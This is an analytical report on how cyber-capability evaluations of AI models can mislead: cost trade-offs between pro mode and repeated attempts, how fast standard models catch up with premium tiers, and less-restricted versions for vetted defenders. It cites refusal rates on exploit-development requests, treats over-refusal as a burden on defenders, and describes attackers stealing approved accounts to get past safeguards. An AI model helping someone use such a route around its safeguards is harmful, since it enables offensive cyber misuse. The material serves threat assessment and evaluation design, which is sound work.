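For a fixed budget, the better choice depends mainly on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. This may help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber results with Deep Think were poor after adjusting for cost.

OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, at $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Pro mode costs the same per token as standard mode. The comparison below uses a budget of $5 and these assumptions:

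- A standard answer uses 20,000 output tokens and a pro answer uses 100,000. The prompt is short enough to ignore.
- Astra has a 20% chance of solving the task on each standard attempt, and Sol has a 5% chance. The attempts are independent.
- Pro mode makes five attempts and picks a correct one 70% of the time when there is one.
- A user who can't check the answers picks one at random, unless a model judges them. The judge costs as much as one standard answer and is as good as OpenAI's selector.

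| What $5 buys | Success if the user can check answers | Success if the user cannot |
|---|---|---|
| One Astra answer in pro mode | 47% | 47% |
| Five standard Astra answers | 67% | 20% |
| Four standard Astra answers and a judge | 59% | 41% |
| 25 standard Sol answers | 72% | 5% |

A user would do better to buy standard attempts if they can check the answers, and otherwise to use pro mode or a judge almost as good as OpenAI's. Sol would need to succeed only 4.4% of the time to match five attempts with Astra. If tasks varied in difficulty, the extra attempts would be worth less.

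The table also shows how a test can overstate what a user gets. A tester who reports pass@5 for standard Astra would publish 67%. A user who asks once and cannot check the answer has a 20% chance of a correct answer with the standard model and 47% with Pro, so the published score is too high for both.

The case for repeated attempts was similar in the previous generation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Pro* lists per-token prices six times those of the standard GPT-5.5. If one Pro answer used as many billed tokens as one standard attempt, it would cost more than the five standard attempts that raised GPT-5.5's score so much in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

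A subscription can make a premium answer cheaper than a standard one bought through the API. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses all 200 GPT-6 Pro messages every week gets about 870 a month, at 23 cents each. Under the assumptions above, the same answer would cost $5 through the API, and a standard Astra answer would cost $1. Results that adjust for API prices can therefore understate a premium tier's value to a heavy subscriber. Few attackers would want to copy 870 prompts by hand, but someone with a few dozen hard questions might be willing to copy those.

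ChatGPT users who switch to Pro may also be switching to a stronger model. OpenAI's ChatGPT rate card lists GPT-6 Pro as Astra and ordinary GPT-6 as Sol. A tester who compared the two in the app would measure the difference between the models as well as the effect of extra computation.

### How long does a premium tier stay ahead?

On tests given to both premium systems and standard models, a standard model has matched or passed the premium score within about six months, and sometimes much sooner. The table gives the time from the premium tier's release until that happened. In the last row, the time runs until SecureBio's test in June 2026.

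| Premium tier | Test and score | Standard model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, 29% | GPT-5 with a higher token limit, 29% | Six days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | FigQA, 78.3% without tools | Claude Opus 4.6 with tools, about the same | Eight weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Hard challenges in attackers' skills, 4 of 12 | Gemini 3 Pro, 11 of 12 | Three and a half months |
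| GPT-5.2 Pro | World Class Bio, 63.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol, about 68% | Six months |

The two shortest leads ended when a rival developer released a model, while the two longest compare models from the same developer. The researchers who accidentally ran GPT-5.2 Pro guessed from the release of Opus 4.6 that the Pro model had led the field in biology for at least two months. That estimate is reasonable for the whole market, but too short for someone who tests only OpenAI's standard models.

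Some leads may last longer. On OpenAI's biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.9 points above the standard GPT-5.5. The standard model had improved on GPT-5.4 by only 1.35 points in seven weeks. At that pace, standard models would need about eight months to match GPT-5.5 Pro's score. This projection is rough because it relies on a single upgrade, and one large improvement could close the gap much sooner.

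Companies often release a new premium tier while the previous one still outperforms their standard models. GPT-5.5 Pro came out four months after GPT-5.2 Pro, when GPT-5.2 Pro was still ahead of OpenAI's standard models on World Class Bio. A tester who always waits for the standard model can therefore stay a few months behind what subscribers are using.

### Versions with fewer safeguards for vetted users

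Safeguards also hinder people who defend computer systems, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic now offer approved users versions of their models that refuse less. Google has done the same with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, according to Patience.

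OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak and has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often three versions of its model agreed to carry out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login:

| Version | Who could use it in August 2026 | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | 2.0% |
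| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Users approved for Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These figures measure whether the model responds, not whether its answer works. The requests were also unusually risky, so the figures do not show that Sol refuses nearly all security work. Removing OpenAI's outer filters barely changed the result, because the model itself still refused. The large change came from the Cyber version, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and do better at specialised tasks.

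The gap in skill is much smaller and does not always favour the Cyber version. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym. On the harder ExploitBench, Sol with Daybreak Blue did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, perhaps because the Cyber version sometimes wrote shorter reports. Approved users therefore mostly gain permission to use skills that the public model already has.

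Access depends on the model as well as the user. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch, a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and some companies that protect critical infrastructure, had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's latest rules, Daybreak Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Users who want fewer refusals need Daybreak Red, which is open to approved organisations but not individual applicants. The newer GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra.

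In April 2026, Anthropic announced that major technology companies and other organisations would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find and fix software flaws (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The initial group had roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Since October, many more people have been able to apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, all including recent Mythos models. Individual researchers on a paid plan can apply for the first level, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation for offensive work such as penetration testing. Specialized Access, which Glasswing members now have, allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic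 prohibits some activities at every level, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

Some customers can also benefit from a restricted model through an agent product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that companies on its Enterprise plan could use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests patches. A tester with access only to Fable 5 could not measure how well that product works.

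A test of the public API model can understate what approved users can do, by far more than leaving out a premium tier would. The best guide to what these users can do is a test with filters off and few refusals, though such a test overstates what the public can do. If approved users can also turn on pro mode, a public test in standard mode misses the effects of both pro mode and fewer restrictions.

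An attacker who would never qualify for these versions could still use them by stealing an approved account. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September 2026, and Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication at every level. As more people gain access, attackers have more accounts to target, and a threat assessment based only on the public model leaves out this growing risk.
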